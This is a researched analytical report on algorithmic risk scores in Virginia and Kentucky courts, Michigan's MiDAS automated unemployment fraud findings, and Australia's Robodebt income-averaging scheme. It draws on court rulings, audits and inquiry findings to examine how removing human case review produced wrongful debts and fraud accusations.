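Age largely explains why the tool disappointed. Young people reoffend more often, so they score higher, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because young people seem less to blame. Virginia's judges continued to do so. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and the length of their sentences by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%.

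A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison is undeserved, so these overrides do not show that judges were bad at predicting. The judges were also not simply correcting the tool's errors, since the tool was right about young people's risk of reoffending.

Other overrides are harder to defend, because judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high scores. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps in sentencing, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. The gaps did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores. Full compliance might also have widened them slightly, so neither following the tool nor overriding it reliably narrowed them. Virginia removed the socioeconomic questions in 2013, and Stevenson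 and Doleac found no change in racial disparities afterwards.

A separate tool for sex offenders raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence by as much as 300% for high scores and left it unchanged for low scores. Yet sentences for rape fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, without having tested it directly, that a low score protected judges from blame if the person reoffended, much as Albright argues for bail in Kentucky.

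In *Judging Risk*, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan also found that Virginia judges' use of the tool was "highly variable", and their survey found judges divided over risk assessment in general. A newer study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and theft convictions appears more favourable. Tulane University's January 2024 press release on it, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, reports markedly less jail time for people whom the tool rated low risk, along with apparent discrimination against Black offenders "despite the algorithms' promised objectivity". Less jail time for low scorers is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall reduction, because high scorers got more. The published version of Stevenson and Doleac's study (2024) again reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

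### Newer interviews and trials

Scores can also give judges political cover for harsher decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, who were under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. It found that they invoked scores selectively in pretrial hearings to legitimise punitive conditions. Interviews cannot establish how often this happens, but they are a reason not to assume that a judge who cites a score has followed it.

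In a before-and-after study, something besides the tool may have changed at the same time. Randomised trials avoid this problem. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, developed methods for analysing the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that adds up points for nine risk factors. That trial took place in Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a later trial in Utah, in which the researchers randomly chose which arrested people's cases came with the tool's recommendation. Defendants did not know which group they were in, and the researchers could see all the information available to the judge.

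Such trials isolate the effect of a recommendation better than is possible with Kentucky's or Virginia's records. But a judge makes the decision in both groups, so the trials measure the effect of advising judges, not of replacing them. They do not overturn the evidence from the two states that the effect depends on who receives the advice and may fade.

### What happened when Kentucky bypassed the judge

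Defenders of risk scores can reply that judges wasted a good tool. In one simulation that Albright cites, handing bail decisions to an algorithm cut the jail population by 42% with no increase in crime. Stevenson and Doleac think such simulations may overstate the benefits by treating judges' leniency towards the young as a mistake.

Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky phased in Administrative Release, under which people arrested for certain nonviolent, non-sexual misdemeanours went free without a judge's involvement if their risk scores were low enough. They owed no bail, even if they later missed court. *No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) compared eligible and ineligible defendants in 99 counties before and after the change. Judges had been releasing about 20% of the eligible group on these terms. The programme raised that share by 50 percentage points and cut the group's total hours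 in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

Missed court appearances and rearrests increased more among people who would otherwise have faced money bail. In this group, 12% of those who would have come to court now missed an appearance, and 4.6% of those who would not have been rearrested now were. Albright calculates that ending money bail spared 10 people a longer stay in jail for each additional rearrest. Albright attributes the programme's large effect on bail conditions to its binding rules, since most other bail reforms left the decision to judges.

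The score was only partly responsible for the programme's results. About 75% of all cases had a low enough score, but only 34% involved eligible charges, so the list of offences excluded more cases than the score did. The programme also automated only decisions in the defendant's favour. Anyone it did not release went before a judge as before, so a wrongly high score could deny someone a quick release but could not keep them in jail by itself.

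## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings

Unlike Kentucky, which automated only decisions that helped defendants, Michigan automated accusations. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which until August 2015 issued findings that claimants had committed fraud, often without anyone examining the evidence. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The software ran on logic trees, which are sets of if-then rules, supplied by the agency.

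### From a mismatch to a debt

Khadija Cole's case, as described by the court, followed the usual sequence. Cole received benefits from March to June 2014. The agency later detected a discrepancy in her earnings for part of that period, and on February 12, 2015, MiDAS posted a questionnaire about unreported wages to her online account. Claimants who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to reply. Cole did not reply, and she denies receiving any notice. Two weeks after posting the questionnaire, the software recorded a finding of fraud. An employee had opened the case, but the changes from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" took seconds and are marked "batch" in the log, the label for an automatic step.

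According to the finding, Cole had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June. The identical weekly amounts point to income spreading, in which the agency divided a quarter's total earnings evenly across its weeks. If someone is out of work for the first six weeks of a quarter and then earns $1,000 a week for seven, spreading the $7,000 over 13 weeks gives about $538 a week, so the person appears to have been working during the six weeks of unemployment.

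The agency demanded the $4,706 it had paid Cole for those weeks and a penalty of $18,824, four times as much. She testified that she first learned of the accusation from a bill that arrived around the summer of 2016. She later admitted fraud in an agreed judgment during her bankruptcy, so her case does not establish that the accusation was false. But the agency had not needed any evidence of intent to accuse her, because under the logic trees a missed deadline led to a finding that the claimant had knowingly lied.

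If a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then claimed the person's state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages. Kristen Mendyk lost $5,983.71 in this way between May 2014 and July 2016. The agency had sent the notices to her old address.

### What the state asked for

Michigan deliberately removed case review. The state wrote its request for bids with help from CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy. The district court recounts in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2021) that the request required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and called for automatic decisions when a claimant or employer failed to answer. In August 2011 the state hired a software company, FAST Enterprises, to build the system.

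The agency chose full automation, although CSG had proposed that MiDAS only recommend decisions and that an examiner review each one. An examiner who disagreed with a recommendation would have needed a manager's approval. But CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh, and it recommended income spreading when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures.

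The stated reasons for adopting MiDAS were mostly about money and fraud. University of Michigan STPP (2024), a public policy programme, lists efficiency, less fraud and more revenue. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) adds better customer service and "increased data accuracy". Of the claims made before the launch, the promise of accurate data comes closest to a claim of objectivity, but it concerns the agency's records, not its judgement of who had lied. When complaints mounted in 2015, officials again said that MiDAS was saving money, streamlining the work and rooting out fraud. In Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015), it was a critic, the law professor Steve Gray, who said computers were more consistent than people, though he objected that this system presumed fraud.

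State policy explains the fraud findings better than claims of neutrality do. State law set the fraud penalty at two to four times the overpayment, which gave the agency a financial reason to call an error fraud. Governor Rick Snyder had also signed laws restricting eligibility two years before MiDAS began, according to Bridge Michigan (2021). The share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits later fell from 40% to 27%. Gray, who by then ran the agency under a new governor, said the low rate "was baked into the system".

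Officials blamed the staff cuts on reduced federal funding, which falls when unemployment does. *Michigan To Cut Staff At Unemployment Offices* (Associated Press, 2012) reports that the agency laid off 177 temporary workers at the end of August 2012 and planned to lay off 255 permanent employees on October 1, leaving about 800 people. A department spokesman told CNNMoney, in *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012), that "the economy has gotten better". Officials also said that technology would streamline operations and that the layoffs would save $35 million a year.

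These workers left about a year before MiDAS started, so the news outlet Bridge Michigan is only partly right to describe the system as having in essence replaced them. But the state had already ordered software that could work without them, so managers had less reason to keep them or to rehire later. The shortage was affecting hearings even before the launch. *Employers expect little help from the state in battling phony UI claims* (DeSantis, 2013) reports that in April 2013 the agency's head had to assure state senators that staff would again attend hearings to support employers contesting fraudulent claims above $3,500.

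### How often the findings were wrong

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed many of them, starting with those the computer had decided alone. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts for these computer-only cases. In May 2017, about halfway through reviewing the cases with some human involvement, the agency published figures for them in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

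| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 of about 28,000 |
| Upheld | 1,462 | 7,582 |
| Reversed | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share reversed | 93% | 47.5% |

The Associated Press (2017) put the reversal rate in the second group at about 44%, but the agency's own counts give 47.5%.

The 93% figure means that about 7% of automated fraud findings were correct. It is not a false positive rate, which would require knowing how many honest claimants MiDAS did not flag. The figures count findings, and some people received several. Mendyk received three and another claimant, Hyon Pak, received four, so the 20,965 reversals probably involved fewer than 20,965 people.

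Findings with some staff involvement were wrong about half as often, as one would expect if case review works. But the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, and those staff handled may have had stronger evidence from the start. "Some involvement" could also mean very little. In Pak's case, an employee typed his old handwritten answers into MiDAS and opened the fraud issues, and the software closed them about four hours later.

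Employees who decided cases used the same logic trees as the computer. In 72% of the reversed findings in the staff group, the agency had averaged quarterly wages. An examiner who has to accept an averaged figure will repeat its error, however carefully they read the file. This may be why so many findings with human involvement were wrong.

A reversal does not prove that a claimant was honest, because the agency could reverse a finding when it lacked evidence of intent. The examiners' error rate before MiDAS may have been much lower, but the review cannot show this because it covered only findings made under MiDAS.

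Appeals offer a partial check on the agency's review of its own work. State auditors found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal may have better cases than those who do not, but the agency's review, which did not depend on appeals, produced almost the same result. The agency's other decisions also did badly on appeal. Judges sided with it in 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud, FOX 17 reported in *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

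Bad data added to the errors. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major fault in importing data. Because of this fault, the $47 million system often accused people of fraud without all the information it needed.

### Notices, questions and deadlines

Claimants could have corrected many of these errors by answering the questionnaire or appealing, but only if the agency's notices reached them. Teddy Broe, a plaintiff in the Michigan Supreme Court case *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), had stopped using his online account when his benefits ended. The agency sent its notices to that account, then took his tax refunds in May 2015. It first rejected his appeal as late, but eventually decided in his favour and returned the money.

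Some claimants shared the blame. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had chosen electronic notices, admitted to deleting some of the agency's emails and leaving letters in her account unread. She was no longer seeking benefits, and she says the generic emails gave no sign that anything important was waiting. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, a state lawyer disclosed in court that MiDAS also searched for fraud in claims up to six years older than the system. People with claims that old had even less reason to keep checking their accounts.

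The questionnaire made it hard for claimants to give an innocent explanation. CSG had suggested removing answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as that the overpayment was a mistake, but had also wanted the form to explain the accusation. The agency's new form left out the facts behind the accusation and, unlike the old one, did not warn that not responding would lead to a finding of fraud. One question, quoted in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* (2018), began "Did you intentionally provide false". Some answers elsewhere on the form triggered a fraud finding even if the claimant denied intent. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*, a 2016 state audit found that even claimants' saying they had applied for benefits because they needed the money could count as a sign of fraud.

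The 30-day limit on appeals then made missing a message much more harmful. The agency could accept a late appeal for good cause, but it left this out of its notices. Even a prompt appeal did not always protect a claimant's money. Grant Bauserman appealed a $19,910 demand on time, but the agency took his tax refund six months later, before resolving the dispute. It declared its findings void in September 2015. In practice, the burden of proof had moved from the agency to the claimant, as it did under Robodebt in Australia.

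### Why nobody stopped it sooner

The agency could have caught the legal problem before launch. Michigan law already required the agency's designated representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and the district court thought software was clearly not a representative. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had previously run the agency and later led its policy group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules but that his advice "went unheeded". He also said he had not reviewed whether income spreading was legal.

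Sharon Moffett-Massey, then the agency's director, ordered the automated findings to stop in August 2015 after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, a US Labor Department official told her that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules, and the department formally disagreed in November. The state auditor documented the system's failures in two reports, published in February and April 2016, well after agency employees had noticed them.

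### The settlements and the suit against the contractors

In early 2017 the state settled *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal lawsuit against agency officials, and agreed to suspend collection on the automated findings and review them. By August it had finished the review and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

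Refunds did not compensate people for harm such as bankruptcy. Bauserman had sued for damages in 2015, but the agency argued that state law gave him other remedies. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can seek damages when the state violates their constitutional right to due process and no adequate remedy exists. The dissenting justices objected to the new test, and two of them thought only the legislature could create this right to sue. The court assumed the claimants' allegations were true and did not decide whether the agency had violated their rights. The state then settled for $20 million. According to the University of Michigan's STPP program, those affected had waited nearly nine years.

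Cahoo and four others sued the contractors and agency staff in federal court in 2017. FAST and CSG argued that the agency alone had set the rules. In 2021, the district court allowed the claims against the two companies to continue, reasoning that wrongful findings were a foreseeable result of CSG's advice and FAST's design, but it did not find either company liable. Courts have since faced a similar question about companies that sell hiring software.

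In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court granted immunity to two supervisors, Geskey and Moffett-Massey. The four remaining claimants had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency accused them, and the agency had sent them notices and offered appeals before taking any money. The judges said that no clearly established law made those procedures inadequate, but did not decide whether the procedures were constitutional. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending then.

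MiDAS stayed in use, with staff making the fraud findings. In April 2023 the agency announced a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte for a replacement called uFACTS (*New modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023). A year later it was still not in place. Jackson (2024) reported that state auditors planned to wait a couple of years for the new system before examining the agency again.

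## Robodebt: how officials were removed from debt decisions

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used tax records to find and recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It began with pilots in 2015, went fully online in September 2016 and ended in late 2019. Its software used a fixed calculation, not machine learning. It divided a person's recorded pay by the number of fortnights in a period, worked out how much benefit someone with that income should have received each fortnight, and counted anything paid above that as a debt. Robodebt often averaged earnings over a whole year, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency had averaged them over a quarter.

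The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, designed and ran the scheme. A separate Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. A royal commission, which is a type of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023 and referred six people for further investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of that investigation, reproduces many of the officials' emails, so it is possible to compare what they claimed before the scheme began with what they said once people complained. (All sums are in Australian dollars.)

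### How officials checked debts before 2015

Australian law ties benefits to what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when work is scarce. Recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and officials have compared these reports with other agencies' records for more than 30 years. The tax office could supply figures from employers, but employers had to report only each worker's total pay for the financial year. A mismatch could mean that a recipient had hidden income or had earned the money while off benefit.

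Officials therefore treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year they chose about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, according to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). A compliance officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Although officers concentrated on the most suspicious files, their reviews in 2009–10 found that about 25.5% of discrepancies involved people whom Centrelink had paid correctly, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on Robodebt.

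Officers sometimes averaged a person's annual income, but their manual allowed this only as a last resort, after they had tried "every possible means of obtaining the actual income information". It also warned that averaging over 12 months would give the wrong result for someone who had worked only part of the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this older practice had apparently overestimated income in few cases and had led to few complaints, if any.

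The old process's weakness was its limited capacity. In November 2014, a Human Services official wrote that the department had received matches for 260,000 people for the previous financial year but had enough staff to review only about 30,000 of them.

### The five changes

The royal commission identified five differences between the old process and Robodebt:

1. Tax data became the main evidence of what a person had earned. The department could raise a debt from them even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed the figures.
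2. The burden of proof moved to recipients, who had to supply details that contradicted the tax data or face a debt and possibly a 10% penalty.
3. Averaging became automatic whenever a recipient did not provide other information that the department accepted.
4. The process moved online, with the aim of reducing the involvement of staff and preferably ending it.
5. Recovery went back about five years, whereas officials had previously reviewed one year at a time.

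Going back so far made it much harder for recipients to meet the new burden of proof. The department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former employer that they had been on benefits. The Senate committee pointed out that recipients lacked the legal powers compliance officers had to demand pay records.

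Minutes of an August 2015 meeting between the two departments record that the aim was "for auto debt calculation, debt recovery and appeals to be automated". In practice, staff kept a role when a recipient disputed the figures. Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge, explained in January 2017 that the system calculated a debt automatically only if the recipient had accepted the tax office's details or had not engaged at all. These automated decisions affected people who had not understood what they were confirming and people who had never seen the letter.

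The department had previously added the penalty only after making contact with the person. Under the new design, a recipient who did not make contact would receive it automatically.

### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job, spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no income, and reports all this correctly. Actual benefit reductions depended on a recipient's circumstances, but in this simplified example the first $100 earned in a fortnight has no effect, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents.

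The person earned nothing while on benefit and was entitled to the full amount. Averaging divides the year's pay of $13,000 by 26 and assigns $500 to every fortnight. That is $400 above the free area, so the person appears to have been overpaid by $200 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a false debt of $2,600, and a 10% penalty would add $260.

More generally, if a person earns *Y* dollars in a year, all of it while off benefit, then

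false debt = *n* × *t* × (*Y*/26 − *F*)

where *n* is the number of fortnights on benefit, *F* is the free area and *t* is the reduction for each dollar above it. (The formula applies when the averaged income is above the free area and the reduction is no larger than the benefit.)

Suppose a second person worked during the 13 fortnights on benefit, earned $1,000 in each and declared none of it. This person was overpaid by $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in total, provided the full benefit was at least $450 a fortnight. Averaging again produces a debt of $2,600, because both people have the same annual pay and the same number of fortnights on benefit. The calculation therefore overcharges the first person, who was honest, and recovers less than half of what the second person owes.

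The system could avoid the first error if the employer had reported the right dates. It averaged pay over the period of employment in the tax record, so if that period was the first 13 fortnights, it would have assigned no income to the other 13. But employers did not have to give those dates. The tax office told the Senate committee that 49.1% of the income records it sent in 2016 showed a full year's employment, though the actual job could have been shorter. Even accurate dates would not have prevented the error for someone who held a casual job all year but had shifts in only half of it.

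Human Services had evidence of the problem before ministers approved the scheme. In November 2014, its staff applied averaging to a set of cases from 2010–11. Averaging produced an overpayment in 94% of cases and no debt in 6%. Officers using the manual process a year earlier had cleared about a quarter of discrepancies. The two sets of cases were different, but the officers had reviewed those most likely to involve overpayment, so one would expect them to have cleared a smaller share than averaging did. An internal document from December 2014 recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%.

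### Letters without a telephone number

The department planned 866,857 reviews covering the three financial years from 2010 to 2013. At the old rate of about 20,000 a year, they would have taken 43 years. By late 2016 the system was sending up to 20,000 notices a week.

The expected savings depended on keeping recipients from dealing with staff. The department drew on "behavioural insights" (research on how people respond to the way choices are presented) and left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. It also told compliance officers to direct recipients to the website. Many recipients lacked the means or ability to use an online system.

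Others never received the letter. The department sent it to the postal address or online account on file, even if the person had left benefits years earlier and moved house. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect most recipients to have their income averaged automatically. It launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilots.

By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 76% of people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404 recipients. Some of these debts may have been correct, since some people had earned steady wages or had failed to declare them, but the department had no evidence of fortnightly income to tell those people from the rest. The share was higher than the roughly 60% who had failed to respond in the pilots. One likely reason is that people who logged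 on were asked to confirm their employer's name and total pay, and many did so because the total was right, without having been warned that the system would then average it.

The software sometimes deleted income that a recipient had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice if an employer appeared under two names. In March 2016, a staff member raised the risk of double counting and asked whether to fix it, noting that recipients would still have a chance to respond. Scott Britton, who headed the compliance branch, testified to the National Anti-Corruption Commission that, because the system was not ready, he had resisted pressure from Golightly to launch it. It went live in September 2016, while he was on leave. The department had planned to test the screens on users in 2017.

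### "Trusted" data

The idea for Robodebt began with a claim about accuracy. In early 2014, compliance branch staff were looking for ways to work more efficiently. Jason Ryman, a director there, asked colleagues in April why the department needed "additional verification to apply and assess trusted third party data". By September, officials were calling the plan the "Trusted Data Assessment".

Officials used this claim of objectivity to justify ending case review. The claim was partly true, since an employer's report to the tax office is probably a more reliable record of a year's pay than a recipient's memory. But entitlement depended on fortnightly income, which the tax data did not show. Ryman knew this, because he wrote in the same email that they would have to "make some assumptions associated with smoothing income over an extended period". Smoothing meant assuming that people earned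 the same amount every fortnight, and that assumption was unreliable.

A second claim, about automation itself, appeared in a reply that Ryman drafted after the Department of Social Services objected in January 2015 that averaging did not fit the law. He wrote that automated assessment "will reduce administrative error". Automation repeats an error in the method in every case, though it may well reduce slips in arithmetic or data entry. The claim probably had little influence outside Ryman's department, since his superior, Mark Withnell, did not use the draft to answer the objections.

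Officials were still describing the tax data in this way after ministers had approved the scheme. In February 2016, seven months before the full launch, they prepared material for the new social services minister, Christian Porter, describing the data as "the trusted source", which would free the department from being "dependent on customer and business information". But the tax data also came from employers. The department would no longer collect the more detailed information that could have shown when a person had earned the money.

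Officials presented the recipient's right to reply as the safeguard. James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt* quotes their February 2015 briefing to ministers, in which they wrote that recipients could provide evidence "to correct the calculation of entitlement should they choose to". Officials thus acknowledged that the calculation might need correcting, but they treated silence as a choice, even though someone who had moved house might not have received the notice.

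### Savings and the "welfare cop"

Most of the argument for the scheme was about money. A draft briefing from January 2015 called the existing method "cumbersome" and estimated gross savings of $1.2 billion, more than the combined cost of the other proposals in the package. Officials also described the plan as deregulation, because employers and recipients would have to supply fewer documents.

The savings depended partly on the errors. On 22 January 2015, Andrew Whitecross of the Department of Social Services told Withnell that averaging could at most identify possible discrepancies, and only for people who had been on benefit for the whole period covered by the tax data. He said small discrepancies were unlikely to reflect misreporting and were not worth investigating. By Whitecross's account, which nobody contradicted, Withnell did not dispute these criticisms but replied that his department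 lacked the staff to collect the missing information, and that it would not reach $1.2 billion if it excluded people with small discrepancies or those who had been on benefit for only part of the period. The honest worker in the example above is in the group Whitecross wanted to exclude.

In the May 2015 budget, the government estimated that the whole package would save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. In December, it extended the scheme to two more years of tax data and expected to save a further $1.3 billion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the data and assumptions behind such estimates and give them to the finance department. The assumption that every year's unreviewed discrepancies contained large debts was doubtful, because officers had already reviewed the worst 20,000 or so files for each year and had probably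 found most of the money.

The department never made the savings it expected. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. The Community and Public Sector Union, which represented Centrelink workers, told the Senate committee that the decision to replace human oversight was "absolutely based on a desire and an imperative to save money". The union had an interest in protecting jobs, but the internal documents largely support its claim.

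Ministers also wanted to look tough on welfare fraud. Scott Morrison, who became social services minister in December 2014, said the next month that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", because Australians would not put up with people who "rort" (cheat) the system. Notes that Marise Payne, the minister for human services, made of a February 2015 meeting about the proposals include the words "cracking down" and a question about what they could do without legislating. The government announced Robodebt in the same package as a fraud taskforce that included federal police officers. According to The New Daily (2023), the scheme's declared purpose was to "detect, investigate and deter suspected welfare fraud and non-compliance". But an averaged debt was not evidence of fraud, and recipients with irregular earnings could easily make honest mistakes in their reports.

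Officials and ministers wanted many more reviews than staff could carry out because they were under pressure to save money and catch cheats. The claim that the tax data could be trusted made it easier to believe that the reviews did not need staff. This claim mattered more than the promise of better data did in Michigan, because officials used it specifically to justify no longer checking with employers. But there is little sign that anyone would have considered ending those checks without the savings target.

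### What the budget proposal left out

The proposal no longer mentioned averaging by the time it reached the cabinet committee that decides on spending. A draft sent to Payne in January 2015 had described it openly. The version Morrison signed on 20 February referred only to using tax data "in this way", although it did record Social Services' advice that the law would have to change.

On 27 February, Withnell told two Social Services officials that a revised plan would not use averaging to calculate debts. Britton, who was also at the meeting, did not remember this and said it would have surprised him, because he had always understood averaging to be the essence of the plan. Later that day, on Withnell's instructions, staff deleted a passage from the draft explaining that the system would spread a person's income evenly over the period of employment. They wrote instead that the new approach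 "will not change how income is assessed", and recorded that it needed no new legislation.

The royal commission found it impossible to believe that anyone closely involved thought averaging had been dropped, because the number of planned reviews stayed at 866,857 and the estimated savings fell only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials. It did not refer him to prosecutors because the admissible evidence was not enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

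The committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015. Its members worked mainly from short summaries, and the papers did not mention averaging, so a belief that averaging was accurate or neutral cannot explain their decision. They had been promised large savings and assured that the method of calculation would stay the same.

### "The methodology has not changed"

The same assurance became the main defence. In August 2016, shortly before the full launch, the department responded to employees' doubts with a recorded conversation in which Ryman and a colleague described the care they had taken to follow the rules and not change how the department assessed income. By December, news outlets were reporting on people with plainly wrong debts. On 4 January 2017, Barry Jackson, the department's acting head, told Porter that the scheme was working as it should and used an approach about 30 years old.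 According to an internal explanation written the same day, the method of calculating a debt "has not changed" and averaging applied only if a recipient did not provide detailed information.

There was some truth in this, because officers had used averaging for decades. But they had used it after trying the recipient, the employer and any other source. Robodebt asked only the recipient, and used averaging if they did not answer. Some officials may have thought that giving people every chance to respond amounted to the same thing. A Human Services policy official approved the pilot's design in May 2015 on condition that averaging was "the last resort".

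Alan Tudge, by then the human services minister, went further in a private message to the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, on 7 January, denying that the department simply averaged a person's income across 26 fortnights. His denial was accurate for recipients who had supplied payslips and for some whose employers had reported part-year dates, but the department did average the income of anyone who had not replied and whose tax record covered the full year. He also acknowledged in the message that a change in July 2015 had put "greater onus on the recipient". According to the royal commission, ministers maintained in public that the system had not changed at all.

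That morning, an adviser had given Tudge poor information, telling him that the tax office provided data "for every reporting period (fortnight)". By the next day Tudge had begun to doubt this, and asked how the system could detect a discrepancy when it often had no fortnightly figures. Golightly explained to colleagues that the first match compared only total pay and dates of employment. The system used fortnightly figures later, when it calculated the debt. Unless the recipient had supplied better figures, the department had only an average for that step.

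## Why Australia's legal and complaint bodies did not stop Robodebt

After compliance officers stopped checking individual cases, government lawyers, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and an appeals tribunal were left to catch Robodebt's errors. By March 2017, all three had reason to think that raising debts from averaged income was unlawful. The government continued to do it until November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

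### Legal advice

The Human Services officials who designed Robodebt believed the law already allowed averaging. In June 2014 they cited a section of the Social Security Act that permits a form of averaging in a few specified circumstances. They had completely misunderstood the section, according to a summary of the royal commission's report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released. They were not lawyers, and by early January 2017 their department had still not taken legal advice on how the scheme used averaging.

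The Department of Social Services consulted its lawyers, who advised in late 2014 that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", because the law required officials to use fortnightly income. Social Services passed this objection on to Human Services in January 2015 but did not hand over the advice itself, although government rules required it to.

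In February 2015, Scott Morrison signed a document recording the need for new legislation, but the budget proposal he submitted the next month did not mention it. The royal commission found that he did not ask why, and so let the proposal mislead Cabinet.

In January 2017, with complaints in the news, Human Services' acting head, Barry Jackson, finally asked for legal advice. The royal commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's permanent head, told officials to stop working on the advice because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. The department's lawyers had found only weak arguments for averaging, but its chief counsel did not recommend an outside opinion. The office that coordinates the government's legal work asked whether the scheme raised a significant legal issue, then dropped the question after an unrecorded conversation with the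 chief counsel.

Social Services, meanwhile, asked a lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice for a new opinion, which this time accepted averaging as a last resort. The royal commission concluded that the opinion was wrong, that an official had pressured the lawyer, and that the department had obtained it as "cover". Calling averaging a last resort did not solve the legal problem, because a year's total pay does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, even after other inquiries have failed.

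In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft of the outside advice that the department should have had from the start. Social Services paid the bill but never asked the firm to finalise the advice, and the official who had commissioned it did not brief the minister. Human Services had also paid the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers for a critical report on the scheme, but never received the report.

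### What the Ombudsman said about accuracy

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about government agencies. AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond 'quiet criticism'* (2023) notes that the office can also open an investigation on its own initiative, which a court cannot do. It opened one into Robodebt on 10 January 2017 because of the number of complaints, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

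The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, published the results that April in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). He was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department when it made its decision. This is a very weak standard. If the department knows only a person's pay for the year, an averaged debt counts as accurate even if the person earned nothing while on benefit.

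Glenn also rejected claims that Robodebt had a 20% error rate. About 20% of the people who received letters turned out to have no debt, close to the rate under the old manual process. He was right that asking someone to explain a discrepancy is not an error, but the similar rates could not show that the other 80% of cases were correct. Suppose 100 people receive letters and 60 do not reply, about the share in the 2015 pilots. The system gives all 60 an averaged debt. If 20 of the 40 who reply show that they owe nothing, the "no debt" rate is 20%, even though it is 50% among those who replied. Under the old process, an officer could have requested pay records from the other 60 people's employers.

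The complaints in Glenn's report suggested that many debts were too high. The department had originally demanded a total of $16,211 from five people whose cases he described. After they gave it more information, it reduced the total to $1,210, and two of them owed nothing. People who complain to an Ombudsman are not a typical sample, so these cases do not give an error rate for the whole scheme. Human Services told Glenn it had not modelled how many debts were too high or too low, but its own 2014 analysis had found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount.

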